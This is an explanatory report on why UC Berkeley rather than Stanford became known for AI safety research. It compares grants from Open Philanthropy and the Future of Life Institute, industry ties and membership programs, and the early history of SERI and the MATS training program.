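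The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about safety and report serious incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models. These proposals resemble several of the Transparency Index's indicators, which isn't surprising, as Bommasani was the report's first-named author and Liang also worked on it. Dawn Song and others from Berkeley were co-authors. Later that year California passed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and protects whistleblowers.

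Li was one of more than 20 authors, so it is hard to tell whether she changed her mind. The simplest explanation is that people who disagree about the likelihood of extinction can still agree on disclosure. Bommasani has helped bring this approach to Europe as one of the 13 experts who wrote the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the code, developers of the most advanced models are expected to assess the risk of losing control of them.

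### Alignment research at Stanford

Stanford has also produced one of the most widely used alignment methods. Companies usually collect people's judgments about which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those judgments, and use that model's scores to train the chatbot. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford, including Chelsea Finn, Christopher Manning and Stefano Ermon, introduced direct preference optimization, which skips the second model.

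For each pair of answers, the method compares the chatbot with a copy of itself from before the training. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the chatbot now gives the preferred answer and the rejected one, and let r₁ and r₂ be the copy's probabilities. Training adjusts the chatbot to make this quantity as small as possible:

−log σ(β × [log(p₁/r₁) − log(p₂/r₂)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β controls how strongly the training holds the chatbot to its original behavior. At the start, p and r are equal, so the expression in square brackets is zero and σ gives 50% because the chatbot has learned no preference. Suppose that after some training it is twice as likely as before to give the preferred answer and half as likely to give the rejected one. With β at 0.5, σ now gives 67%, the implied probability that people will choose the preferred answer.

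Meta used the method to train Llama 3, and many smaller groups adopted it because it is simple and takes little compute. But it depends on people knowing which answer is better, so it doesn't help when a model is so much more capable than its users that they can't tell. That is the situation people worried about existential risk have in mind.

Other Stanford researchers have come closer to CHAI's interests. Dorsa Sadigh, one of the Stanford Center for AI Safety's first four professors, studies how robots can learn what people want by asking them to compare possible actions. She started this work at Berkeley with Anca Dragan. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $153,820 for alignment research by Barrett and Scott Viteri. Viteri is one of the two students on the center's people page who list alignment as their subject. Open Philanthropy has also supported Liang.

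Liang's earlier project for the Future of Life Institute shows how safety research at Stanford can overlap with these concerns without being about extinction. The institute's summary of the project, *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*, is mainly about the risk that an AI system will keep acting confidently in conditions its designers never considered, such as a self-driving car in a natural disaster. Liang proposed training systems for the worst case within a range of conditions, and having them detect when they are outside that range and fall back on something safe. This approach would also help with a superhuman machine, but the summary's examples are cars.

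The two departments have largely trained each other's faculty, so academic training doesn't explain the difference between the campuses. Ng, Liang, Sadigh and Finn all earned their doctorates at Berkeley. Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Jacob Steinhardt earned theirs at Stanford, where Ng advised Abbeel and Liang advised Steinhardt. Ng and Liang knew the subject well enough to build a center like CHAI at Stanford, but they preferred to work on other things.

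## Which university the philanthropic money reached first

The first big round of private grants for AI safety research reached Berkeley and Stanford on the same day in July 2015, and Stanford got more of the money. Berkeley moved well ahead a year later, when Open Philanthropy paid for the launch of CHAI. Grants to CHAI still account for nearly all of the funding gap between the two campuses.

### The 2015 round

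Most of the money came from Elon Musk, who promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute after the open letter Russell had drafted. On July 1, 2015, the institute named 37 teams that would share about $7 million (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the round. Daniel Dewey, who helped the institute run the competition, later became Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk.

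Russell received $342,727 for work on machines that learn what people want by observing them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning*. Paul Christiano, a Berkeley doctoral student who later became one of the best-known alignment researchers, received $50,000 for *Counterfactual Human Oversight*. He wanted a system to act as a human operator would have told it to, so that people could keep some control without approving every decision.

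Three Stanford computer scientists received a total of $605,973 from the Future of Life Institute, about 50% more than the two at Berkeley. Percy Liang received $255,160 for work on systems that meet conditions their designers never considered. Stefano Ermon received $250,000 for *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents*, which aimed to provide guarantees for calculations such as a self-driving car's estimate of whether a pedestrian will cross. Alex Aiken received $100,813 for *Verifying Deep Mathematical Properties of AI Systems*, on proving that complicated AI software does mathematics correctly.

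Two other awards had Stanford connections. The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* mentions a study of AI's economic effects by Michael Webb and an $88,050 award to Jacob Steinhardt, then a Stanford doctoral student, for a summer program in rationality and cognition. Steinhardt's award was for education, so it is weak evidence about research at Stanford.

A year before CHAI existed, researchers at Berkeley and Stanford answered the same call for proposals in different ways. Both Berkeley projects were about getting machines to do what people would want, while the three in computer science at Stanford were about making machines reliable. Five projects is a small sample, and the institute's preferences affected which ones it funded, but this is decent evidence that the difference in interests came before the difference in funding.

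### The grants since then

Open Philanthropy made most of the later grants. Many also appear on the website of Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna do much of their giving. The table covers grants to faculty and centers on each campus for AI risk research, and excludes Webb's study and Steinhardt's summer program.

| Date | Grant | Berkeley | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
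| July 2015 | Future of Life Institute, five projects | $392,727 | $605,973 |
| August 2016 | Launch of CHAI | $5,555,550 | |
| March 2017 | Percy Liang, planning | | $25,000 |
| May 2017 | Liang, safety and alignment | | $1,337,600 |
| October 2017 | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan | $1,450,016 | |
| November 2018 | Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar | $1,145,000 | |
| November 2019 | CHAI, students and postdocs | $200,000 | |
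| December 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt | $1,111,000 | |
| January 2021 | CHAI, renewal | $11,955,246 | |
| 2021 | Liang, renewal | | $1,500,000 |
| February 2025 | Dragan's laboratory | $775,000 | |
| April 2025 | Christopher Potts, interpretability | | $743,500 |
| Various | Other grants | $4,246,329 | $4,771,612 |
| **Total** | | **$26,830,868** | **$8,983,685** |

Berkeley received about three times as much as Stanford, but $17.7 million of Berkeley's money, or about two-thirds, went to CHAI. Without that money, Berkeley's total is $9.1 million, compared with Stanford's $9.0 million. Work led by Liang received about $6.1 million of Stanford's total, also about two-thirds.

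A single grant makes up about 60% of the "other grants" at each university. At Berkeley, it is $2,587,634 for computing power for safety research, according to Open Philanthropy's published list of grants. At Stanford, it is $2,937,000 for Liang to build a test of AI agents' cybersecurity skills, which Open Philanthropy funded through a call for tests of agents on important real-world tasks. Open Philanthropy also gave $739,866 for a software engineering test at Berkeley and $880,000 for a Stanford project on whether AI agents can come up with research ideas.

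Several of the smaller grants funded research on protecting AI systems against inputs designed to fool them. Dawn Song and David Wagner each received $330,000 at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy gave Dimitris Tsipras $330,792 to study the same subject at Stanford. It also gave $100,000 to Dan Boneh, a Stanford cryptographer, and his student Florian Tramer, calling the gift "a small nudge" toward research it thought would matter for safety. The Future of Life Institute gave $250,000 to Dorsa Sadigh's Stanford project, *Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems*, which is about robots that predict what people will do and want.

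The two grants from early 2025 were also nearly equal. Dragan's laboratory received $775,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*, and Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Interpretability Research* lists $743,500 for Potts. Apart from CHAI, Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have favored either university.

The two universities differed much more in when the money arrived. By the end of 2019, grants with known dates totaled $9.9 million at Berkeley and $2.0 million at Stanford. At least $3.8 million of Stanford's money was for testing language model agents, which barely existed in 2019. Much of Stanford's money therefore arrived after Berkeley already had its reputation in AI safety.

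### What the totals leave out

Some of CHAI's money went through BERI, the independent charity that helps university researchers. Besides the three grants for staff and engineers described earlier, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $1,126,160 for computers and a part-time administrator to look after them. Another $1,050,000 paid for interns' stipends, software and computing, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*. The five grants bring Open Philanthropy's spending on CHAI to about $21.2 million.

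Stanford's total leaves out about $2.1 million that Open Philanthropy gave to SERI, most of whose early work was not about AI. Both totals leave out government and company money, as well as fellowships for individual doctoral students. The first group of fellowships came to about $1,245,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*.

Berkeley's total is also a little too high as a measure of work done there, because four of the eight professors named in the launch grant were at Cornell or Michigan.

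### Why Open Philanthropy paid for a center

The launch grant was then Open Philanthropy's largest for AI risk, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Open Philanthropy explained the grant by saying that donors who succeed in building new fields very often fund new academic centers. It expected a center to help curious researchers learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it, and to let people already committed to the subject spend more time on it. It also thought other computer scientists might come to see AI safety as a normal part of machine learning.

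The argument from history is weaker than it looks. Open Philanthropy was still studying how fields develop, and it described the pattern as an impression of the efforts that had worked. If donors who failed also paid for many centers, the pattern is weak evidence that a center helps.

More specifically, Berkeley got the center because Russell worked there. The funder valued his unusual focus on these risks, his skill at explaining them, and his good reputation throughout the field.

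Russell already had about $340,000 for his own group from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA (the US military's research agency), and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust (a British charity). But he had committed most of it, or soon would, and he didn't plan to announce a center without substantial new funding. He estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year.

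Open Philanthropy knew of no other donor likely to offer that much money soon. The Future of Life Institute had about $4 million left to give away in its program, which was less than CHAI's launch grant.

The US National Science Foundation was a more realistic alternative. Russell had applied to it for a grant of roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, or up to $1 million a year, compared with the $1.1 million a year that Open Philanthropy provided. These grants are very competitive, and Open Philanthropy didn't expect a decision until well into 2017, so it didn't wait. Berkeley might have got a similar center a year or two later if the application had succeeded.

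### Whether the forecast came true

Open Philanthropy also recorded a forecast to check its judgment later. It gave a 50% chance that in two years CHAI would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors would think CHAI had a reasonably good reputation. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published the result.

The spending half of the forecast looks doubtful. To reach $2 million a year, CHAI needed about $0.9 million a year on top of the launch grant. The Leverhulme money averaged $150,000 a year, and BERI's first grant for helping CHAI totaled $403,890. CHAI could still have reached $2 million by finding other donors or by spending the launch grant faster than planned. In November 2019 it received another $200,000 for students and postdocs, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. The five-year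 renewal described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* comes to about $2.4 million a year by itself, so CHAI did eventually reach roughly the forecast size.

The half of Open Philanthropy's forecast about reputation probably came true. In its recommendation *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, cites Dewey's 2017 view that CHAI was helping the field grow. That is weak support, because Dewey worked for Open Philanthropy, which was CHAI's main funder and had also given grants to Founders Pledge. The better evidence is that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted three of CHAI's safety papers by the end of 2018, since its reviewers had no reason to care whether the forecast was right.

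### The offer to Percy Liang

Open Philanthropy made some effort to involve Liang. In March 2017 it gave him $25,000 so that he would have time to work out with its staff whether he should get a much larger grant. Two months later it approved $1,337,600 over four years.

Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* gives reasons much like those for the CHAI grant. Open Philanthropy wanted to train younger researchers, make progress on technical problems and establish AI safety as a field. It was "highly confident" that Liang shared its interests and values. The page doesn't mention founding a center, though, and Liang planned to spend only about a fifth of his research time on the project, with about three graduate students.

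Liang proposed to choose from a list of topics that included defending systems against attack, verifying software, getting a system to recognize what it doesn't know, and giving machines goals in ordinary language. He thought the general principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks, although that would be hard to check. Open Philanthropy disagreed with him about which problems mattered most but let him choose anyway, and acknowledged that he had once persuaded Dewey of the value of research Dewey had doubted.

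Five months after Liang's grant, Berkeley received one with almost the same stated aims. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research*, Levine and Dragan would each spend about 20% of their time, with help from four graduate students, studying how robots misbehave when their objectives are slightly wrong. They received about $363,000 a year, compared with about $334,000 for Liang. Dewey investigated both grants.

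These grants paid for research, but they don't seem to have turned the recipients into public advocates on extinction risk. Liang and Levine are not among the AI scientists from the two campuses who signed the 2023 statement. Neither is Abbeel, although he and Tamar received $1,145,000 for work on making AI decisions easier to interpret, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)*. Dragan did sign, but she had been one of CHAI's founding investigators before this grant. A missing signature is weak evidence about any one person, but together these cases suggest that a grant of this size doesn't reliably change what a professor cares about.

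The renewal of Liang's grant is evidence that he didn't simply lose interest in alignment. Open Philanthropy had said it would most likely stop funding him if he decided alignment wasn't a good fit for him or his students. Instead, it renewed the grant in 2021 with $1.5 million over three years, about 50% more per year than before. CRFM opened under his direction that same year, with a much broader purpose.

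Altogether, Liang's projects have received slightly more than the $5.6 million Open Philanthropy spent to launch CHAI. The comparison is a bit unfair, because his money came in separate grants over many years and nearly half was for the cybersecurity test. He might have founded an alignment center if offered that much at once. Someone else at Stanford may also have asked for such a center without leaving a public record, since funders rarely publish the requests they refuse. But Open Philanthropy was hardly neglecting Stanford if it was paying a professor there to consider a larger grant.

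### Larger gifts for other purposes

Both universities have received larger gifts that had no comparable effect. In November 2014 the Hewlett Foundation gave Berkeley, Stanford and MIT $15 million each for research on cybersecurity policy. Each grant was nearly three times the size of CHAI's launch grant and came almost two years earlier.

Hewlett gave Berkeley and Stanford the same sum for the same purpose, so its money can't explain why they differ. Berkeley used its share to found the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, and Stanford started the Cyber Initiative. The Berkeley center later took up AI, including catastrophic risks, but few people would name it first when asked about AI safety at Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's published grants for the center's work on AI standards total only $45,000.

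HAI is a better example of how a donor's purpose can affect a university's identity. In 2020 it announced grants funded by Michelle Yee and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. Six teams received first-year funding, and each could get up to $2.5 million in total. Their subjects included AI tutors, tax administration and wearable robots that help people walk. These suited an institute meant to involve every part of the university, but none was about keeping control of machines more capable than people.

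Stanford therefore had access to donors who could have paid for a center like CHAI. HAI raised money for a broad program because its founders wanted one, and the donors presumably liked the plan. It is just as hard to separate Open Philanthropy's wishes from Russell's, since both were interested in AI safety before they agreed on a center.

### What the money changed

Open Philanthropy's money made CHAI possible in 2016, but the research program was already under way. Russell and his colleagues published their paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in June of that year, two months before the center opened. A smaller grant from the Future of Life Institute may have helped with that work, but Stanford had received more from the institute.

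The launch grant mainly increased the number of people who could do this work. By the 2020–21 academic year, CHAI was funding and training 25 to 30 doctoral students, according to Founders Pledge, and it usually took about seven interns a year. Its annual workshop drew 85 people in May 2019 and 150 online the next year. Russell could not have paid for this with the grants he had in early 2016. A newcomer who wanted to study the control of advanced AI could now apply to a center with staff, visitors and other students, and Stanford had nothing comparable.

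CHAI also depended heavily on one donor. According to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*, by June 2022 it had received more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, almost $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 95% of the money from these three sources. If it had stopped funding CHAI, the center would probably have become much smaller, whatever Russell wanted.

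Steinhardt's grant shows how easily the totals can mislead. Open Philanthropy gave $1,111,000 for his students to work on robustness, how machines learn values, and ways to combine different people's preferences. The award, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* dates to December 2019, counts for Berkeley because he had taken a job there. If Stanford had hired him and he had won the same grant, Stanford would lead by $10.1 million to $8.0 million, excluding CHAI.

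The money mostly widened a difference that already existed, though it widened it a great deal. Russell's interest predated the money, and the 2015 proposals already differed in the expected direction. Without the launch grant, Berkeley in 2016 would have had a famous professor with unusual concerns and a few students, which might not have been enough to give the whole university a reputation for AI safety.

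## Startup and industry ties at the two universities

More of Stanford's students than Berkeley's become company founders, but AI professors at both universities have started companies worth billions of dollars. Both universities also sell companies access to their AI researchers. Industry ties are therefore a weak explanation for why only Berkeley became known for work on existential risk. They better explain why so much of Stanford's safety research is about cars and aircraft.

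### Why commercial ties might matter

*Is Silicon Valley Corrupting Stanford?* (Bateman and Baker, 2026) describes how investors court Stanford undergraduates. Theo Baker, a senior whose reporting for the student newspaper led to the resignation of Stanford's president, says that venture capital firms pay older students to scout freshmen, that some firms fund only freshmen and sophomores, and that some investors teach classes. He also describes a professor who made more than $20 billion by investing in his students' companies.

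Stanford has its own money at stake. Gupta (2026), in *Stanford’s big AI bet*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief financial officer had recently joined the university's board of trustees, which also includes partners from three venture capital firms. About $21.6 billion of Stanford's $60.1 billion in investments was in private equity, mostly venture capital and similar holdings. Gupta, a master's student, wanted "strong firewalls between corporate interests and academic decisions."

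A professor in these surroundings has good reasons to build AI. They can start a company if they find a cheaper way to run a large model, but probably not if they prove a theorem about off switches. Companies will also pay for research that makes a self-driving truck more reliable. A professor who says the technology might kill everyone could upset donors, investors and colleagues who own shares. These incentives would lead most people to avoid the subject even if nobody forbade it.

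The last step of this argument is the weakest. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so talking about the danger evidently didn't stop companies from raising money. Strauss and colleagues found that 16% of generative AI papers from leading companies were about safety and reliability, a higher share than at universities. They also argue that ideas about existential risk influenced research at companies before research at universities. Discussing extinction may have been more awkward in 2015, when the two campuses were starting to diverge and far fewer executives talked about it.

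Baker and Gupta also say little about how professors choose their research, and neither compares Stanford with Berkeley. Berkeley's AI students feel a similar pull toward industry, at least by the time they graduate. Of the 23 new doctoral graduates who told BAIR their plans in 2026, 16 named a company, including one who had co-founded his own. Only four were going solely to universities. Stuart Russell advised two of the graduates. One, who studied how language models reason, went to OpenAI, and the other, who studied AI safety, went to Google DeepMind.

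### Founders among the alumni

The financial data company PitchBook ranks universities by the number of alumni who have founded venture-funded companies. Its 2026 ranking counts founders whose companies raised money between January 2015 and August 2026. The graduate figures come from Bleizeffer (2026), *PitchBook’s 2026 Top Universities, Ranked By Number Of MBA Startup Founders*, and the undergraduate figures from Poets&Quants for Undergrads, *PitchBook’s 2026 Top Universities, Ranked By Number Of Undergrad Startup Founders*.

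| | Stanford | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Founders with undergraduate degrees | 1,997 | 2,380 |
| Their companies | 1,787 | 2,155 |
| Money those companies raised | $252.7 billion | $139.4 billion |
| Founders with graduate degrees | 5,508 | 2,468 |
| Their companies | 4,189 | 2,035 |
| Money those companies raised | $318.6 billion | $338.3 billion |

Berkeley has ranked first for founders among undergraduate alumni four years in a row, which suggests that the campus isn't sheltered from business. But it has about four times as many undergraduates as Stanford, so a Stanford undergraduate is still roughly three times as likely to become a founder. Among graduate alumni, Stanford has a large lead in total founders, and its lead per student is even larger because Berkeley has somewhat more graduate students.

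The funding totals are a poor guide because a few companies dominate them. OpenAI accounts for $181.9 billion, and PitchBook credits a company to every university its founders attended. An OpenAI co-founder has a Berkeley doctorate. If Berkeley's graduate total includes OpenAI, the company makes up more than half of it.

Stanford has a stronger startup culture, by a factor of two or three. But the ranking covers every kind of business and includes MBA graduates with no ties to AI research, so the companies that professors run are more relevant.

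### Professors with companies

| Professor | University | Companies and industry posts |
|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang | Stanford | Co-founded Together AI, Simile AI and Marin |
| Fei-Fei Li | Stanford | Co-founded World Labs; chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, 2017–18 |
| Andrew Ng | Stanford | Co-founded Coursera; chief scientist at Baidu, 2014–17 |
| Ion Stoica | Berkeley | Co-founded Conviva, Databricks and Anyscale |
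| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley | Co-founded Covariant, a robotics company; joined Amazon in 2024 |
| Jitendra Malik | Berkeley | A research director at Facebook AI by 2019 |

Liang's list comes from Common Crawl's *Percy Liang* page. Together AI, which rents out computing power for running open models, was worth $8.3 billion after raising $800 million (SiliconANGLE, *Together AI raises $800M to grow its AI-optimized public cloud*, 2026). Li was also on Twitter's board (Stanford Sustainability Forum, *Fei-Fei Li*, 2026). Her company, World Labs, builds models of three-dimensional spaces. In February it announced $1 billion in new funding from investors including Nvidia and AMD (World Labs, 2026). In September AMD agreed to buy it for $8.2 billion and make Li its chief scientist, according to news headlines collected by Toolradar.

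Berkeley's companies are at least as big. Investors valued Databricks, which sells data and AI software, at more than $100 billion in 2025. Stoica is its executive chairman and also directs Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab, according to his conference profile on Sched. He has since helped start SkyPilot, which came out of the same Berkeley research group as Databricks and Anyscale and has raised $20 million, according to The Next Web's *Databricks’ cofounder just raised $20M to be the Switzerland of AI compute*.

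Some companies have founders from both universities. Sergey Levine of Berkeley and Chelsea Finn of Stanford co-founded Physical Intelligence, a robotics company that hired two of BAIR's 2026 graduates, one of them Levine's student. Dawn Song of Berkeley co-founded Virtue AI, which sells security for AI systems, with colleagues who include Carlos Guestrin and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford. Guestrin and Koyejo are affiliates of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, so professors at either university can build a business on AI safety.

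Part-time jobs in industry are common too. Marco Pavone, another affiliate of the Stanford center, is a researcher at Nvidia, and Azalia Mirhoseini used to work on the reliability of Anthropic's models, according to the Stanford Center for AI Safety. At Berkeley, Malik was both a founding director of BAIR and a Facebook employee, and Facebook AI (2019) said professors with such dual roles had greatly helped set up its partnership with the lab.

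These cases cover only prominent AI professors, so Stanford may still have the higher rate of industry ties. But a large difference should be visible among the best-known people, and it isn't. Some of Berkeley's ties also predate the recent boom. Databricks dates from 2013, and Abbeel worked at OpenAI and co-founded Covariant within about a year of becoming one of CHAI's founding investigators.

### What companies get for their fees

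Both universities run membership programs in which companies pay an annual fee to support research and meet the people doing it. Stanford's are easier to describe because their prices and benefits are published.

| Program | Annual fee | What the higher-paying members get |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | $50,000, $150,000 or $300,000 | Recruiting, meetings with faculty, a part in choosing research themes |
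| Stanford AI Lab | $250,000 | Recruiting, retreats, informal work on research projects |
| HAI | $75,000, $350,000 or $1 million | A budget to spend on research that suits the company |
| BAIR Open Research Commons (Berkeley) | Not stated | Joint projects, space in the lab, shared intellectual property |

The Stanford Center for AI Safety offers members who pay $300,000 a year "direct influence on research direction" by letting them work with faculty to define major projects, according to its *Industry Affiliates Program* page. It also tells prospective members that joining will help them comply with regulations and show the public they take safety seriously. A visiting researcher costs another $75,000.

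In February 2026 the center's core members were Torc Robotics, which develops self-driving trucks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and NRI was an associate member. The center's other sponsors included Ford, Siemens, GE's research arm and IBM, along with Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. This list fits the center's research on vehicles and other machines well. None of the three members is a leading developer of large language models.

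The sums are modest, though. In an earlier brochure, the Stanford Center for AI Safety used the same names for its two membership levels and priced core membership at $300,000 and associate membership at $100,000. At those prices, the three members would together pay $700,000 a year, less than a third of the annual value of CHAI's five-year renewal from Open Philanthropy. According to the brochure, faculty are free to choose their own topics and methods.

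HAI charges more. According to Stanford HAI's *Industry* page, a company paying $1 million a year can direct $550,000 of it to research projects that match its priorities. Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program* brochure lists a three-year founding membership at $5 million a year. That figure may be the total for all three years, because at $5 million a year a member would control only 23% of its fee, compared with 55% at the $1 million level.

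The brochure carries endorsements from executives at Google, IBM and Wells Fargo. Accenture joined HAI's affiliate program when the program started, according to AIwire's *Accenture Becomes Inaugural Member of Corporate Affiliate Program at Stanford HAI* (2022). HAI invites members to help shape research on several subjects, including the safety of AI agents and robots. But companies are more likely to ask about the safety of robots in their warehouses than about the risk of human extinction from AI.

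The Stanford AI Lab is the closest comparison to BAIR. In 2019 it charged companies $200,000 a year to join its affiliates program, whose members included Google and the Chinese transport company DiDi, according to The Stanford Daily's *Inside the program that partners Stanford labs with private companies* (2019). The reporters asked the lab's 18 faculty members about the program, and each was unaware of it, didn't reply or declined to comment. The fee has since risen to $250,000, and the Stanford AI Lab's *Affiliates* page now lists UST Global and Evernorth as members.

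By November 2020 the program at BAIR included Alibaba, Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, and had funding for more than 20 joint projects. Facebook alone planned up to eight projects a year for five years, each with a student, a professor and one of its own researchers. Berkeley students were to lead the projects, and BAIR expected the results to be public. But the university and the company would share any intellectual property equally, whereas Stanford's rules for affiliate programs forbid such special rights.

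Clarifai (2024), an AI company, announced that it had joined Berkeley's program, which was still growing. Outside BAIR, the venture capital firm Lightspeed (2025) gave $500,000 to start a partnership with the Sky Computing Lab, the lab's first such deal. Lightspeed wants to help turn the lab's research into products, and it presented the deal partly as a response to cuts in government science funding. Those cuts could push both campuses closer to industry.

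A fee can affect research without changing anyone's conclusions. In the 2019 article, the Stanford research critic John Ioannidis cited a finding that company-sponsored studies were three times as likely to favor industry. A proof about a neural network is hard to slant that way, but a sponsor can easily influence which network a researcher studies.

Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the companies and universities in their sample, which suggests that companies don't steer academic research mainly by taking part in it. They noted that researchers constantly move between the two sectors, so hiring may matter more than joint projects. They didn't report shared papers separately for each campus, and their sample mostly excluded robotics, which is a large part of both universities' work with companies.

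### The ties of the people in charge

The two universities' industry ties are too similar to explain by themselves why Berkeley became the academic center of Bay Area AI safety. A defender of the industry explanation could reply that a university's reputation for safety depends on a few people rather than on campus averages, so Stoica's billions are irrelevant if he has no say over CHAI.

Startup and industry ties seem to explain part of the difference. Russell isn't known for a company on the scale of Databricks or World Labs, and CHAI got most of its money from a donor who wanted research on extinction risk and had no product to sell. At Stanford, Li and Liang have each led one of the best-known organizations and founded a large AI company. Li also worked at Google in 2017 and 2018, between conceiving HAI and launching it. The Stanford Center for AI Safety has depended partly on corporate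 members since its early days.

But the dates don't fit very well for most of these people. Liang had already chosen to work on reliability when Open Philanthropy first funded him in 2017, five years before he co-founded Together AI. Clark Barrett and Mykel Kochenderfer were verifying aircraft collision avoidance software before their center had any members. In November 2023, shortly before she started World Labs, Li said she was more concerned about present risks. Her time at Google came earlier and could have influenced her, but it could equally have followed from an existing interest in applying AI.

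Several people at Berkeley also don't fit this explanation easily. Song has co-founded companies and signed the statement on extinction. Anca Dragan also signed it. She praised BAIR's partnership with Microsoft in a comment published by Microsoft Research and later took a senior job at Google DeepMind. Abbeel was building a robotics company when he joined Russell in calling for stronger action on extreme risks.

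Commercial interests are more worrying when professors advise on policy. Together AI makes money from open models, and Liang co-wrote an influential paper on how much danger such models add. Li published her objections to California's SB 1047 about a month before World Labs announced its first $230 million in funding. Neither case shows that money changed anyone's mind, and Berkeley's Song also co-wrote the paper on open models. Stronger evidence would be a Stanford professor who dropped work on extinction risk after founding a company, but none of the professors discussed here did that.

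## How a Stanford training program came to run in Berkeley

By 2021 Stanford had many students interested in existential risk, two professors willing to lead them, and money from the funder that had launched CHAI. That year the university's existential risk initiative, SERI, started MATS, a program to train alignment researchers. MATS soon settled in Berkeley, and about two years later it dropped Stanford's name. The program's history is the closest thing to a test of what Stanford lacked.

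### A class on preventing human extinction

Paul Edwards was about to move from Michigan to Stanford when Stephen Luby, whom he had never met, emailed to ask whether he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards told The Stanford Daily that he said yes immediately. They started developing the class in 2018 and first taught it in spring 2019. A year later it had about 100 students.

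Edwards had expected students to worry about AI surveillance, misinformation and weapons that choose their own targets. Some were more worried that AI would become as smart as people and destroy them, according to a 2023 Washington Post article reprinted in the Anchorage Daily News. So this fear had reached Stanford freshmen years after the rationalist community left for Berkeley.

Luby said Open Philanthropy contacted him about funding after the first class. SERI launched in May 2020, and Open Philanthropy at first agreed to pay for 10 to 20 summer projects at $7,500 each, or $150,000 at most. In January 2021, eight months after the launch, it awarded $1.5 million over two years for education about catastrophic risks of all kinds. The Post reported that Open Philanthropy gave more than $1.5 million to launch SERI, but most of that money came from the later grant. By June 2022 two other funders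 had added $185,000, according to the EA Forum.

Students did much of the organizing. Until 2019 Stanford's effective altruism group had only one real organizer. Two years later its members had helped organize an online conference with more than 1,000 attendees and were helping SERI run a summer internship for about 70 people.

### Directors from outside AI

Luby is an epidemiologist, and Edwards is a historian of technology whose first book was about the military origins of AI. They could teach students why AI might be dangerous and help them find mentors. But a student who wants to study what happens inside a neural network needs a supervisor who can judge which experiments are promising, and neither man worked in that field.

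SERI was also short of staff to fill the gap. When Founders Pledge recommended SERI to donors, it said the initiative hoped to develop more teaching on unaligned AI and wanted about $100,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher. Edwards had no tenured post, and SERI needed a similar sum toward his salary.

The two directors disagreed about AI. Edwards told the Washington Post "Not happening" when asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity. He thought too many people would be involved for another 20 or 30 years. He also complained that alignment researchers published on online forums without review by academic experts. The release of ChatGPT convinced him that the subject deserved some attention, but he still thought climate change was the bigger threat. Luby found the arguments about AI's dangers more persuasive and had rearranged his AI lessons to help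 students see the danger as imminent.

Their disagreement probably mattered less than their fields, since Luby could no more supervise alignment research than Edwards could.

### Four cohorts under Stanford's name

MATS originally stood for "ML Alignment Theory Scholars", where ML means machine learning. SERI began a pilot in fall 2021 with one mentor, Evan Hubinger, who was then at MIRI. For six weeks the scholars worked 10 hours a week, reading alignment research and rewriting earlier posts more clearly. Hubinger then chose who would go on to a two-month research project.

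Ryan Kidd, who now helps run MATS, was one of five people in that pilot. He told the podcast Into AI Safety that he had come through a Cambridge reading course and met the organizers in Berkeley. They invited him to help with the next round. One of the two founders then left, and the other stayed for only one more program. Within a year, the people running MATS had little connection to Stanford.

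| Cohort | Organizers | Scholars | Open Philanthropy's grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2021–22 | SERI | 5 | $195,000 |
| Summer 2022 | SERI | 31 | $1,008,127 |
| Winter 2022–23 | SERI and BERI | Not stated | $2,047,268 |
| Summer 2023 | SERI and BERI | 60 | $1,669,782 |
| Winter 2023–24 | MATS | 63 | $2,641,368 |

Open Philanthropy funded the pilot through BERI and kept using BERI for the later cohorts. In the summer of 2023, only $428,942 went through BERI. The other $1,240,840 went to a nonprofit called AI Safety Support, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support*. Open Philanthropy spent about $4.9 million on the four cohorts with Stanford's name, more than twice what it gave SERI directly.

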